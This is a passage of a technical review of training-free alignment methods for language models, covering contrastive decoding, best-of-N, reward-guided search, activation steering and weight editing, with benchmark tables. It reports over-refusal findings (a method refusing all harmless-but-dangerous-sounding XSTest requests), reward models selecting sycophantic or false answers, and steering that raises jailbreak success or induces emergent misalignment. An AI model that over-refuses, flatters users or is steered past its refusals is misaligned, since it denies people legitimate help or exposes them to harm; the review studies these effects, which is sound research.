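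The multiple-choice results are also mixed. The share of questions on which the model ranked the best answer first rose from 25.6% to 32.2% for the smallest model. It changed by about one point or less for the other three, with a slight fall for the 33B model. The total probability on correct options, which Chuang and colleagues consider a more stable measure, rose by 13 to 23 points. However, this measure also depends on how widely the scores are spread, which DoLa changes directly, so it is weaker evidence that a model would choose better answers.

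DoLa is strictly training-free, but it needs some labelled questions. The researchers divided each model's layers into two to four ranges and used part of the benchmark to pick the best range. A team using DoLa would need its own small test set and access to the outputs of the model's intermediate layers.

### Steering towards a written instruction

ROSE moves a model away from a bad prompt. SDA (steering-driven distribution alignment) moves it further towards a good one. Xia and Deng (2025), in *SDA*, compare the model's token probabilities with and without a written instruction, such as one to be honest, and exaggerate the difference:

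$$\log P = \log P_{\text{with}} + k\,a\,\big(\log P_{\text{with}} - \log P_{\text{without}}\big)$$

If the instruction makes no difference to a token, the added term is zero, so SDA avoids the shrinking gaps that subtraction causes in ROSE. The strength depends on a fixed setting $k$ and on $a$, which varies by query. To set $a$, the model first writes a draft, which GPT-4.1 scores out of 100. A perfect score gives $a = 0$, a score of 50 gives about 0.46 and a score of 25 gives about 0.91. SDA also makes token choice less random when the instruction has a large effect.

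Xia and Deng report average gains across eight models of 64.4% in helpfulness, 30% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness. These figures are wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, so the honesty gain doesn't mean that 30% more answers were true. A 30% gain could mean that SDA's answer won 55% of the time, lost 25% and tied the rest.

The headline figures also mix two sets of results, one covering all comparisons and the other leaving out cases where the original model wrote gibberish. For each property, the paper gives the more favourable average. Across all comparisons, the gains were 61.2% in helpfulness, 28.4% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness.

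The comparison also favours SDA in two ways. First, GPT-4.1 scored the drafts that set the steering strength and then judged the final answers, so SDA may be partly tuned to what GPT-4.1 scores highly. Second, the original model received no alignment instruction. The ablation study tested the steering and the change in randomness, but not the instruction alone, so a simple prompt might account for much of the gain. On Llama 2 7B Chat, reducing randomness improved honesty and helpfulness but slightly reduced harmlessness.

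SDA computes no gradients and needs no preference pairs, but it does need a stronger model to score a draft for every query, which adds a fee and a delay. A hospital or law firm would also have to decide whether it could send confidential conversations to that model's provider.

### Drafting, checking and rewinding

RAIN, from 2023, lets a model check its own work and back up when it finds a problem. Si and colleagues describe its loop as follows:

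1. The model drafts a continuation.
2. The same model scores the draft against written criteria.
3. If the score is too low, RAIN returns to an earlier token and the model writes a different continuation from there.
4. The loop repeats until the text passes.

RAIN organises its attempts as a tree in which each branch is a different continuation. Harmful branches get poor scores, which make the search less likely to return to them. RAIN keeps the good part of an answer by going back only a short way, whereas best-of-N sampling would generate a whole new answer.

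RAIN is training-free in the strict sense because the model evaluates its own drafts. This also limits the method, since a model that has learned a common misconception will probably approve a draft that repeats it. Self-checking looks more promising for safety, where models can sometimes detect harmful content that they would otherwise produce.

The RAIN paper tests its method on harmful requests, jailbreaks and TruthfulQA, and presents it as an alternative to fine-tuning. Its major drawback is that it is slow. If only one draft in four passes, the model must write four drafts on average and check each one. Si and colleagues left this kind of method out of their experiments because it took much longer than the others.

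### Best-of-N and the goal it shares with RLHF

Best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N complete answers, can use the same reward model as RLHF and serve the same purpose.

RLHF tries to raise the average reward while limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. For any model $\pi$, a little algebra turns that objective into:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

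Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal model from the DPO derivation, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model.

Here is the calculation for a prompt with two possible answers and $\beta = 0.5$:

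| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| True | 0.2 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.65 |

RLHF changes the weights so that the model gives the true answer about 65% of the time. An inference-time method leaves the weights unchanged and samples answers with these probabilities directly. For real text, it can only approximate them, because $Z$ is a sum over every answer the model could write.

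Best-of-N is a rough substitute for RLHF. In the example, the scorer picks the true answer whenever at least one draft contains it, which happens with probability $1 - 0.8^N$. That probability is 67% with five drafts, close to the RLHF result, and 97% with sixteen.

The drift from the starting model also has a simple limit. Suppose no two answers have the same reward, and let $u$ be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. Picking the best of N multiplies that answer's probability by $Nu^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives:

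$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of N. For N = 16, the drift is about 1.84 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Loosely, a selected answer is about six times as likely as before. When answers can tie, as in the two-answer example, the drift is smaller, so the formula gives an upper limit.

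| N | Maximum drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 4.55 |

In best-of-N sampling, each fourfold increase in N takes four times as much computing but moves the output distribution only about 1.2 to 1.4 nats further from the starting model. RLHF can move it much further, and needs the extra computing only once, during training, rather than on every query.

A variant called soft best-of-n comes closer to $\pi^*$. It picks a draft at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, instead of always taking the top one. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) cites a proof that the distribution of its outputs approaches $\pi^*$ as the number of drafts grows. In the two-answer example, the proof guarantees a gap of less than 0.08 nats with 16 drafts.

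Unlike most decoding methods, best-of-N needs only finished answers, so a team can use it with a closed model through an ordinary interface. The cost then depends mainly on the provider's price for N answers.

### What happens when the scorer is wrong

The selected answers can still be poor when drift is low, because both RLHF and best-of-N optimise for whatever the scorer rewards, including bad answers it scores highly by mistake. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising but the real quality stops improving or gets worse.

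Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain a persuasive falsehood, and the reward model gives those answers its highest score. Best-of-N returns a falsehood whenever one appears among the drafts, which happens about 4% of the time with 4 drafts, 15% with 16 and 63% with 100. RLHF has the same problem. If the falsehoods score one point above every other answer and $\beta$ is 0.5, the ideal RLHF model gives them 7% of the time.

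Shapira and colleagues found this pattern with sycophancy, which got worse with more drafts on questions that the reward model got wrong. Extra drafts can't correct the reward model's errors, and they give it more chances to select a bad answer. According to Geuter and colleagues, soft best-of-N can reduce the damage because it doesn't always choose the top-scoring draft. A team can also keep N, the number of drafts, small, or stop increasing it when human ratings on a test set stop improving.

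### Scoring an answer before it is finished

Best-of-N wastes work on drafts that go wrong in the first sentence. Reward-guided decoding scores the text while the model is still writing. In DeAL, one such method, each candidate token gets a combined score:

$$c(y_t) = \log p_\theta(y_{1:t} \mid x) + \lambda\, h(y_{1:t+l}, x)$$

The first term measures how likely the text is under the model. The second, $h$, is a rating of the text based on a lookahead of $l$ tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that rating. The rating can come from a simple rule or a trained model. ARGS and GenARM use trained rewards for each token, while TreeBoN extends several partial answers as a tree and discards those with low scores.

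A reward model trained on complete answers may misjudge a partial one, so some teams train a process reward model, which rates each step.

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) writes answers in blocks, generating several candidates for each block and keeping the best. It samples more candidates for the early blocks because the opening often determines whether an answer will refuse a harmful request or comply. Instead of three candidates for each of four blocks, for example, it might sample six, three, two and one, for the same total of twelve. In a check on 50 prompts, the candidates' scores varied 46% less in the second block than in the first, so later choices had less effect.

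They compared this search with best-of-N using 30 drafts, giving both methods the same amount of compute. GPT-4.1 judged each method's answers against the model's ordinary ones. Averaged over eight models, the search won 77% of these comparisons on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, while best-of-N won 70%. On HarmfulQA the figures were 87% and 79%. The search also beat DPO on the two models tested, although they trained DPO with LoRA, which updates far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning.

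Another of their tests shows how unreliable the scorer could be. GPT-4.1 compared answers from each of eight small models with those from a Llama model with 405 billion weights. Best-of-N lowered the win rates of four small models by about 2 to 7.5 points. The test used 300 prompts, so the smaller drops may be due to chance, but using 30 times as much computation per answer should produce a clear improvement. The blockwise search raised all eight win rates, which suggests that how a method uses a scorer can matter as much as the scorer itself.

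Quamar and colleagues call their method training-free and gradient-free, but under the strict definition it involves training, because it scores helpfulness and harmlessness with a small reward model already trained on human preferences. That model's training data included the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which also supplied some of the test prompts, so the HarmfulQA result is the better guide to how the search would do on new requests.

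One benefit is that a team with separate scorers for harmlessness and writing style can add the scores together and change their relative weights for each customer. RLHF would normally need another training run for each set of weights.

Geuter and colleagues address the cost of generating so many candidates. In their method, a small model drafts several versions of each reasoning step. The system then corrects the rewards for the difference between the small model and the large one:

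$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y \mid x)}$$

A step scores higher if the large model assigns it a higher probability than the small one does. The large model can check a finished step much faster than it can write one, and it writes its own candidates only when the chosen draft scores too low. This cut total response time by up to 28%. The tests covered mathematics and science, where a scorer can often detect a wrong step, so they don't show that the method makes answers safer or less biased.

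*PALC* (Lee and In, 2026) uses a small trained add-on instead of search. The add-on reads the main model's internal state and adjusts the score of each possible next token. The main model stays frozen, and a single setting controls the strength of the adjustment at runtime. Lee and In report that PALC beats most other methods that work during generation and runs at nearly the original speed. It isn't training-free, because each model needs its own trained add-on, but most of the extra computation happens in a single small training run rather than on every query.

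### Which methods still need preference data

| Method | Extra work on each query | What somebody had to train or label | Training-free in the strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, self-reminder or goal prioritisation | A longer prompt | At most a few examples | Yes |
| Intention analysis | An extra turn | Nothing | Yes |
| DoLa | Scores from earlier layers | A small labelled test set | Yes |
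| ROSE | A second run of the model | Nothing | Yes |
| RAIN | Repeated drafts and checks | Nothing | Yes |
| SDA | A draft, a score from GPT-4.1 and a second run | Nothing new | Yes, with a borrowed scorer |
| Adversarial contrastive decoding | A second run of the model | Two soft prompts, on 600 machine-written pairs | No |
| Best-of-N or blockwise search with a reward model | Many candidates and scores | A reward model, usually on human preference pairs | No |
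| PALC | A small add-on | The add-on | No |

Methods that use a trained scorer save less money than readers might expect from their descriptions. In the earlier budget for 100,000 preference pairs, labels cost between \$100,000 and \$2 million, and computing cost \$17,500. A team that collected the same pairs to train a reward model for best-of-N would still pay for the labels. It would save some staff time and the computing for training the language model, but it would pay for extra drafts on every query. At \$5 per pair, the earlier total was \$757,500 including staff, so removing the entire computing bill would save only about 2%.

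A team can avoid most of the labelling cost by downloading a trained reward model, such as Quamar and colleagues' model, which had only about 300 million weights. But the model will reflect the preferences of the people who labelled its training data, including any preference for agreeable answers over true ones. Before relying on it, the team would need to test it on its own questions against some new human labels.

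## Changing the activations or the weights

A team with access to a model's weights can also intervene between the prompt and the token scores. Activation steering changes the activations, the numbers the model computes, each time it runs, while weight editing changes the model itself permanently. Supporters say both methods can fix a fault with far fewer labels than RLHF and without a reward model.

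### The running state inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and the model computes the token scores from its final value.

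Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector on its own. Both add their outputs to the stream, so a developer can add a vector too, and later layers will process it like the rest.

Steering relies on the idea that a behaviour corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. Some evidence suggests that models' activations contain useful information that their answers don't reflect. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using only the activations of LLaMA 7B. The best classifier was right 83.3% of the time, and the gap between the classifiers' accuracy and that of the model's own answers was about 40 percentage points.

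### Steering step by step

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, use a method that later work often takes as its starting point:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour. Theirs were multiple-choice questions that ended with an answer letter. One copy ended with the letter for the behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other with the letter for its opposite.
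2. Run the model on every text and record its activations at the answer letter.
3. Average the activations for the positive examples, do the same for the negative ones, and subtract.
4. Try different layers and strengths on new questions, and keep the best.
5. While the model writes an answer, add the direction to the stream at every token after the user's prompt.

In symbols:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{positive}} - \bar{h}_{\text{negative}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

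Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the positive examples average (2, 1) and the negative ones (0, 1). The direction is the difference, (2, 0). If the model's current activation is (0.5, 3), steering with a strength of 0.5 adds (1, 0) and moves it to (1.5, 3). The second number stays at 3 because it had the same average in both groups. This is why the two texts in a pair should match in everything except the behaviour. If every refusal were shorter than its paired answer, the direction would represent brevity as well as refusal.

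The same addition would move an activation of (2, 3), which already shows plenty of the behaviour, to (3, 3). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of contrastive activation addition, because the method doesn't adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same strength can produce different results in different conversations.

Finding the best layer to steer requires testing. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar search for a refusal direction in models of up to 70 billion weights. Steering strength also needs a limit, because large values made the text visibly worse.

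The 13B model's results compare steering with using a system prompt to request the same behaviour. Each score is the average probability, over 50 questions, that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. Corrigibility means accepting changes that developers want to make.

| Behaviour and goal | No change | Steering | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, lower | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
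| Sycophancy, lower | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Corrigibility, higher | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Refusal, higher | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Steering did slightly better than the prompt on three behaviours and clearly worse on refusal, where adding steering to the prompt did not help. With 50 questions, gaps of a few points may be due to chance. The refusal vector also had no effect at the same strength on the 7B model's free-text answers, which GPT-4 rated 4.62 out of 10 for refusal both with and without the vector.

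Panickssery and colleagues' own figures give some reason to doubt their conclusion that steering hardly affects general knowledge. They gave the model two-option versions of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, so guessing would score 0.50. The model scored 0.63 without steering, 0.57 when steered away from hallucination and 0.58 when steered away from sycophancy. A safety team would want to steer in both of these directions, and steering in either one cut the model's margin over guessing by more than a third.

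### How the main methods differ

Contrastive activation addition edits the whole stream at one layer. Inference-time intervention edits the outputs of selected attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues used their classifiers to rank the heads in LLaMA 7B by how well each one separated true answers from false ones, then edited only the best 48. Each selected head's output shifts by

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

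where $\theta$ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, $\sigma$ is the usual spread of activations along it and $\alpha$ is the strength. The directions are plain averages, but choosing the heads involves training the classifiers, so the method is training-free only in the loose sense.

On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6% for Alpaca and from 55.6% to 88.6% for Vicuna, an early chat model. Vicuna's combined score for truth and informativeness rose less, which implies that its share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Strengthening the intervention made models reply "I have no comment" more often, so a team has to decide how many useful answers to give up for each false one avoided.

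Prompting improved the score more than the method did when both drew on the same 5% of the TruthfulQA questions. The method raised the base model's combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting questions from that 5% into the prompt as worked examples raised it to 49.5%. Doing both raised it to 51.4%. However, the method can run without extra computation. It adds the same constants on every query, so a developer can build them into the model's bias terms, which are constants the layers already add.

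Spectral editing projects activations instead of adding a fixed vector to them. According to Si and colleagues, it keeps the parts of an activation that vary together with the positive examples and suppresses those that vary with the negative ones. The size of the change therefore depends on the activation's contents, whereas addition moves every activation by the same amount. Si and colleagues applied a linear version to the top ten layers of the smaller models for truthfulness, and a non-linear version to the top two for bias.

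Conditional steering adds a check before the edit:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v$$

The switch $g(h)$ is 1 if the current activation resembles those produced by a chosen type of request, and 0 otherwise. In CAST, a method from 2024, a developer can use one direction to represent harmful requests and another to represent refusal. The system adds the refusal direction only when the request matches the harmful-request direction, so it should not affect the response to a question about baking.

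### Removing toxicity from the weights

ProFS, short for Projection Filter for Subspaces, makes a permanent edit. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, begin with pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts. They record the activations for both, in matrices $X^+$ and $X^-$ with one row per text, and calculate:

$$T = (X^+ - X^-)\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right)$$

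The first bracket is the difference within each pair. The second removes the component along $\mu$, the average non-toxic activation, because that direction encodes common words and basic grammar. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

A standard technique called singular value decomposition then finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ in which the differences in $T$ are largest. For GPT-2, the top two corresponded mostly to swear words and insults. ProFS takes the top $k$ directions and removes them from the MLP's output weights $W$ in the upper layers:

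$$W_{\text{edited}} = \left(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top\right) W$$

In the two-number example, if the toxic direction is (1, 0), an MLP that would have added (0.5, 3) to the stream now adds (0, 3). The edited model runs as fast as the original because the change is already in its weights.

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with DPO on a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, using prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. Lower scores are better.

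| Pairs used | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 47.9% | 40.7% |
| 50 | 47.4% | 30.6% |
| 500 | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | 37.6% | 26.6% |

With 50 pairs, ProFS had already achieved most of its effect and DPO almost none. With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187, but even three minutes is short, so the main advantage of ProFS is that it needs less data. ProFS did slightly reduce the model's quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose by about 9% with ProFS and barely changed with DPO.

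Without the step that protects $\mu$, the edit reduced toxicity to 9.9% but made the model write nonsense. Editing the first ten layers instead of the later ones raised toxicity to 75%.

ProFS also worked well when labels were wrong. With half the pairs labelled the wrong way round, its toxicity score was 28.2%, compared with 51.4% for DPO, which left the model more toxic than before training. Swapping the texts in a pair reverses the direction of the difference between them, but ProFS removes everything along that line either way. However, ProFS removes the largest differences it finds, so if the texts in each pair differed more in topic than in toxicity, it would remove the model's grasp of the topic.

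A broader test used 500 preference pairs in which GPT-4 had written the better answers. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, chose the Mistral 7B edited with ProFS over the original in 78.2% of comparisons, and the version trained with DPO over the original in 74.1%. This suggests that ProFS can do more than remove swearing. But the full dataset has 42,500 pairs, and DPO normally learns from far more than 500, so the result shows that ProFS is better with little data but doesn't show that it could replace a full training run.

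### How much data these methods use

Pan and colleagues say that training-free methods often need no labelled datasets. That is true of a safety prompt but not of most steering.

| Method | Data used | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | Hundreds of pairs | One behaviour |
| Inference-time intervention | 41 to 81 questions, with about seven labelled answers each | Common misconceptions |
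| ProFS | 50 to 500 pairs | Toxicity |
| Spectral editing, in Si and colleagues' tests | 1,000 pairs | Bias |
| Spectral editing, in Si and colleagues' tests | 2,000 pairs | Truthfulness |
| RLHF on Anthropic's public dataset | About 170,000 pairs | Helpfulness and harmlessness |
| RLHF for Llama 2 | 1.4 million pairs | General assistant behaviour |

The 2,000 pairs for truthfulness are about 1.2% of the size of Anthropic's dataset and 0.14% of Llama 2's. At \$5 each they would cost \$10,000, compared with \$500,000 for the 100,000-pair project described earlier. Many would cost less, because researchers have taken them from existing benchmarks or generated them. GPT-4 wrote the hallucination and refusal questions for contrastive activation addition. ProFS edits the model without training, but its toxic texts came from a language model that another method had pushed towards toxicity using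 gradients, so producing the data was not training-free.

These ratios make steering look better than it is, because each steering dataset covers a single property and the model usually has to be a competent assistant already. Training can also work with small datasets. The 2,400 examples that improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 covered ten problems, and spectral editing used almost as many for truthfulness alone.

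Steering data has one clear advantage over preference pairs because it stays useful for longer. A question with a right and a wrong answer still works when the model changes, so a team can run the same questions and answers through the next version to compute a new direction. This took Panickssery and colleagues less than five minutes on one GPU, although a team updating its model would also have to recheck the layer and strength.

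A steering direction sometimes still works after the model is trained further. Directions computed from the Llama 2 7B base model also steered the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15, so further training had not completely changed how the model represents these behaviours. This evidence covers only two closely related models. A model with a different design would need its own direction because its internal coordinates are different.

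### Where steering fails

An average direction can hide large differences between inputs. If two of three pairs differ by +3 along a line and the third by −2, the average is positive, but adding it may push the third kind of input the wrong way. Tan and colleagues reported this problem in 2024 with steering vectors that worked on some inputs, failed on others and sometimes produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. Contrastive activation addition had a similar problem with sycophancy in the 13B model, where adding the sycophancy vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60 and subtracting it lowered the score to 0.56.

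Prompting has also proved hard to beat. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well different methods make a model's answers express 500 concepts. In the original tests, prompting beat every steering method. Some newer methods have since scored higher than prompting on AxBench, but the scores cover only whether an answer expresses the concept, stays relevant and reads fluently.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of side effects, including those on mathematics, general knowledge, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. It tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects overall.

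Some of their results for the smaller model show the trade-off. GPT-4o mini scored each quality from 0 to 2, and the table gives the change in score from the unsteered model.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR, a trained steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
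| DiffMean, the difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR produced the strongest effect, but it learns its direction with gradients. DiffMean, which uses the simple subtraction explained above, is strictly training-free, but it had about a third of prompting's effect and did much more damage to the text. More generally, methods without optimisation tended to have the worst trade-offs. The steering methods that come closest to prompting usually need training, which matters when comparing the resources each method requires.

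Steering also worked less well outside English. When Yang and colleagues asked questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, DiffMean kept 46% of the overall benefit it had in English, while prompting kept all of its benefit. With most methods, the answers still expressed the concept but became less relevant and less fluent.

The study has limits. Its concepts were mostly subjects and styles of writing, so a vector for honesty or refusal could behave differently. Both models are small by current standards. Combining the side effects into one number also requires deciding how much each one matters, and a hospital might care far more about truthfulness than fluency.

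The most worrying side effect is a change in safety, since a team may be steering for an unrelated reason. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, and that steering vectors partly overlapped with the direction for refusal. If refusal lies along the second number in the earlier example, a vector of (2, −0.5) meant to make a model friendlier would also make it slightly less likely to refuse.

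*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) includes more extreme examples. It compares steering a model with fine-tuning it on insecure code, which can make the model harmful well beyond programming. In some cases from the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5, the steered model gave a harmful answer to a request that the fine-tuned model refused. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases don't show how often it occurs.

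Overlap between directions explains only part of such effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so steering for A might increase B while steering for B reduced A. Similarity can't explain this asymmetry, because A is as similar to B as B is to A, and it accounted for at most 23% of the variation. A team therefore has to test the steered model's behaviour, not just check that a new vector points away from refusal. The paper also introduces a method that ranks likely side effects in advance, which could help a team decide what to test first.

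### Steering less, and only when needed

Defenders of steering can reply that many of these failures come from making the same fixed edit everywhere. A sparse method changes fewer parts of the model, and there is direct evidence that this helps. Li, Patel and colleagues got a combined truth and informativeness score of 35.4% when they edited every attention head, and 42.3% when they edited only selected heads. Xiao and colleagues extend the idea to several properties at once with sparse activation control, which is meant to keep the edits from interfering with each other.

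Conditional steering is the most natural answer to over-refusal, because most requests would never trigger the edit, but it depends on an accurate check. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the check wrongly fires on 2% of harmless ones, the system would steer about 20 harmless requests towards refusal for every harmful one it catches. A disguised attack could also evade the check, and the refusal vector would then not be applied. Yang and colleagues did not include CAST among their 23 methods, so their results do not show whether steering with a good check would outperform prompting.

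Adaptive methods vary the steering strength with the input, so they can avoid pushing an activation that has already moved far enough. The evidence for them is mixed. A-PSR, which adjusts its strength for each token, was very effective at making the model express the target concept but had more side effects than prompting. AUSteer, which adapts its strength without gradient training, also did not achieve a better trade-off than prompting between expressing the concept and limiting side effects.

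Low strengths look more promising. Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions improved abilities they did not target, and that steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. Steering also lets a developer adjust the strength in small steps, which is hard to do by rewording a prompt. A team with an open model could start with a prompt, add a weak edit for any remaining fault, and stop increasing the strength when results on its tests of relevance, refusal and knowledge begin to worsen.

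## Measuring gains, side effects and running costs

Most results for training-free methods come from their developers, who usually tested the property they wanted to improve. Of the 27 papers that Si and colleagues surveyed, 22 aimed to reduce unsafe answers or jailbreaks. Only five tested for over-refusal, and only eight measured time or memory. TruthfulQA was the most common trustworthiness test, but just nine papers used it. A team can't tell from such results whether a safety prompt also makes a model more biased.

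Si and colleagues ran the same tests on seven published methods and, as a simple comparison, Llama 2's default safety prompt. They tested each on four chat models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Three of the methods had two settings each, so there were eleven interventions per model, including the safety prompt. The tests of written answers used 200 prompts each, and the multiple-choice tests up to 1,000 questions. Another language model, Gemma 3 27B, graded answers to the general questions in MT-Bench from 1 to 10. The study didn't compare the methods with RLHF, so it shows only what each one adds to a finished chat model.

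### Results for Llama 3.1 8B

Higher is better in every column. The TruthfulQA column gives the share of questions on which the model picked the best answer, and the BBQ column gives the share of questions about social groups that it answered correctly.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 90.5% | 30.7% | 83.7% | 7.50 | 45.4% |
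| Llama 2 safety prompt | 97.5% | 36.1% | 73.9% | 7.85 | 28.4% |
| SAGE | 100% | 29.4% | 52.1% | 8.40 | 22.0% |
| Goal prioritisation | 94.0% | 34.6% | 50.0% | 8.50 | 22.0% |
| Intention analysis | 98.0% | 40.9% | 60.5% | 7.08 | 26.6% |
| Activation addition, refusal | 85.5% | 29.7% | 79.2% | 6.81 | 45.4% |
| Activation addition, sycophancy | 99.0% | 33.5% | 80.6% | 4.83 | 45.4% |
| Spectral editing, truthfulness | 90.5% | 30.6% | 83.3% | 7.45 | 44.2% |
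| Spectral editing, bias | 7.0% | 33.0% | 72.6% | 1.01 | 46.5% |
| DoLa, lower layers | 90.5% | 30.7% | 84.2% | 8.39 | 45.8% |
| DoLa, upper layers | 91.0% | 31.0% | 83.7% | 7.90 | 45.5% |
| ROSE | 83.0% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 7.81 | 28.5% |

Every method that clearly improved safety or truthfulness made the model worse on BBQ. SAGE, which makes the model judge a request before answering it, raised refusals of harmful requests from 90.5% to 100% but cut BBQ accuracy from 83.7% to 52.1%. ROSE, which penalises tokens that a harmful prompt makes more likely, raised truthfulness by 14 points but lowered the BBQ score by 15. It also cut the success rate of GCG jailbreaks from 58% to 14%, but the model refused fewer harmful requests that didn't use a jailbreak.

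Two interventions had the opposite of their intended effect. The steering vector for refusal lowered refusals from 90.5% to 85.5%, and spectral editing for bias lowered BBQ accuracy by 11 points. The bias edit also left the model refusing only 7% of harmful requests and scoring 1.01 on MT-Bench, where the lowest possible score is 1.

All four prompt methods, including the plain safety prompt, lowered BBQ accuracy on all four models, and so did ROSE. Llama 3.1 70B lost less accuracy than the 8B model with some methods. Intention analysis lowered its accuracy by about 11 points, compared with 23 for the 8B model, but goal prioritisation still lowered it by 29 points, compared with 34.

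How much a safety method can improve a model depends on how the model behaves without it. Llama 2 7B already refused 98.5% of harmful requests with nothing added, so a safety method could raise that rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. The model also refused 40% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest, and Meta's default safety prompt raised that to 91%.

### What the scores can hide

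Si and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases including "harmful", "I must" and "As an", so a helpful reply containing "As an example" would count as a refusal.

SAGE scored 100% over-refusal on XSTest with all three smaller models. It may really make them refuse anything that sounds dangerous, although its MT-Bench scores rose on two of the three, and Mistral 7B with SAGE scored 9.05, slightly above the unmodified Llama 3.1 70B. The models could also have remarked that a request wasn't harmful and then answered it properly, which the phrase check would still count as a refusal. Reading the replies would show which happened.

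The check can also make a model look less safe than it is. After spectral editing for bias, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 500 tokens per MT-Bench reply, up from 339. An average of exactly 500 suggests that every reply reached a length limit. Text that poor contains few refusal phrases, so the check counts it as unsafe even if nobody could use it to do harm. The 7% refusal rate is a good reason to reject the edit, but it is stronger evidence that the edit broke the model than that it made the model dangerous.

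Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, the paper that introduced SAGE, used a phrase check as well, but they also had GPT-4o rate each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The two measures sometimes disagreed badly. When they attacked an undefended Gemma 2 9B with jailbreaks from a tool called GPTFuzzer, the phrase check counted 48% of replies as refusals. GPT-4o gave the replies an average harm score of 4.76. If 48% had been real refusals with a score of 1, the average could not have been above

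$$0.48 \times 1 + 0.52 \times 5 = 3.08$$

In another test, on Qwen 2.5 7B with intention analysis, the phrase check counted 12% of attacks as successful, while GPT-4o rated every reply completely harmless. GPT-4o can make mistakes too, but gaps this large show that phrase counts should be checked against another measure.

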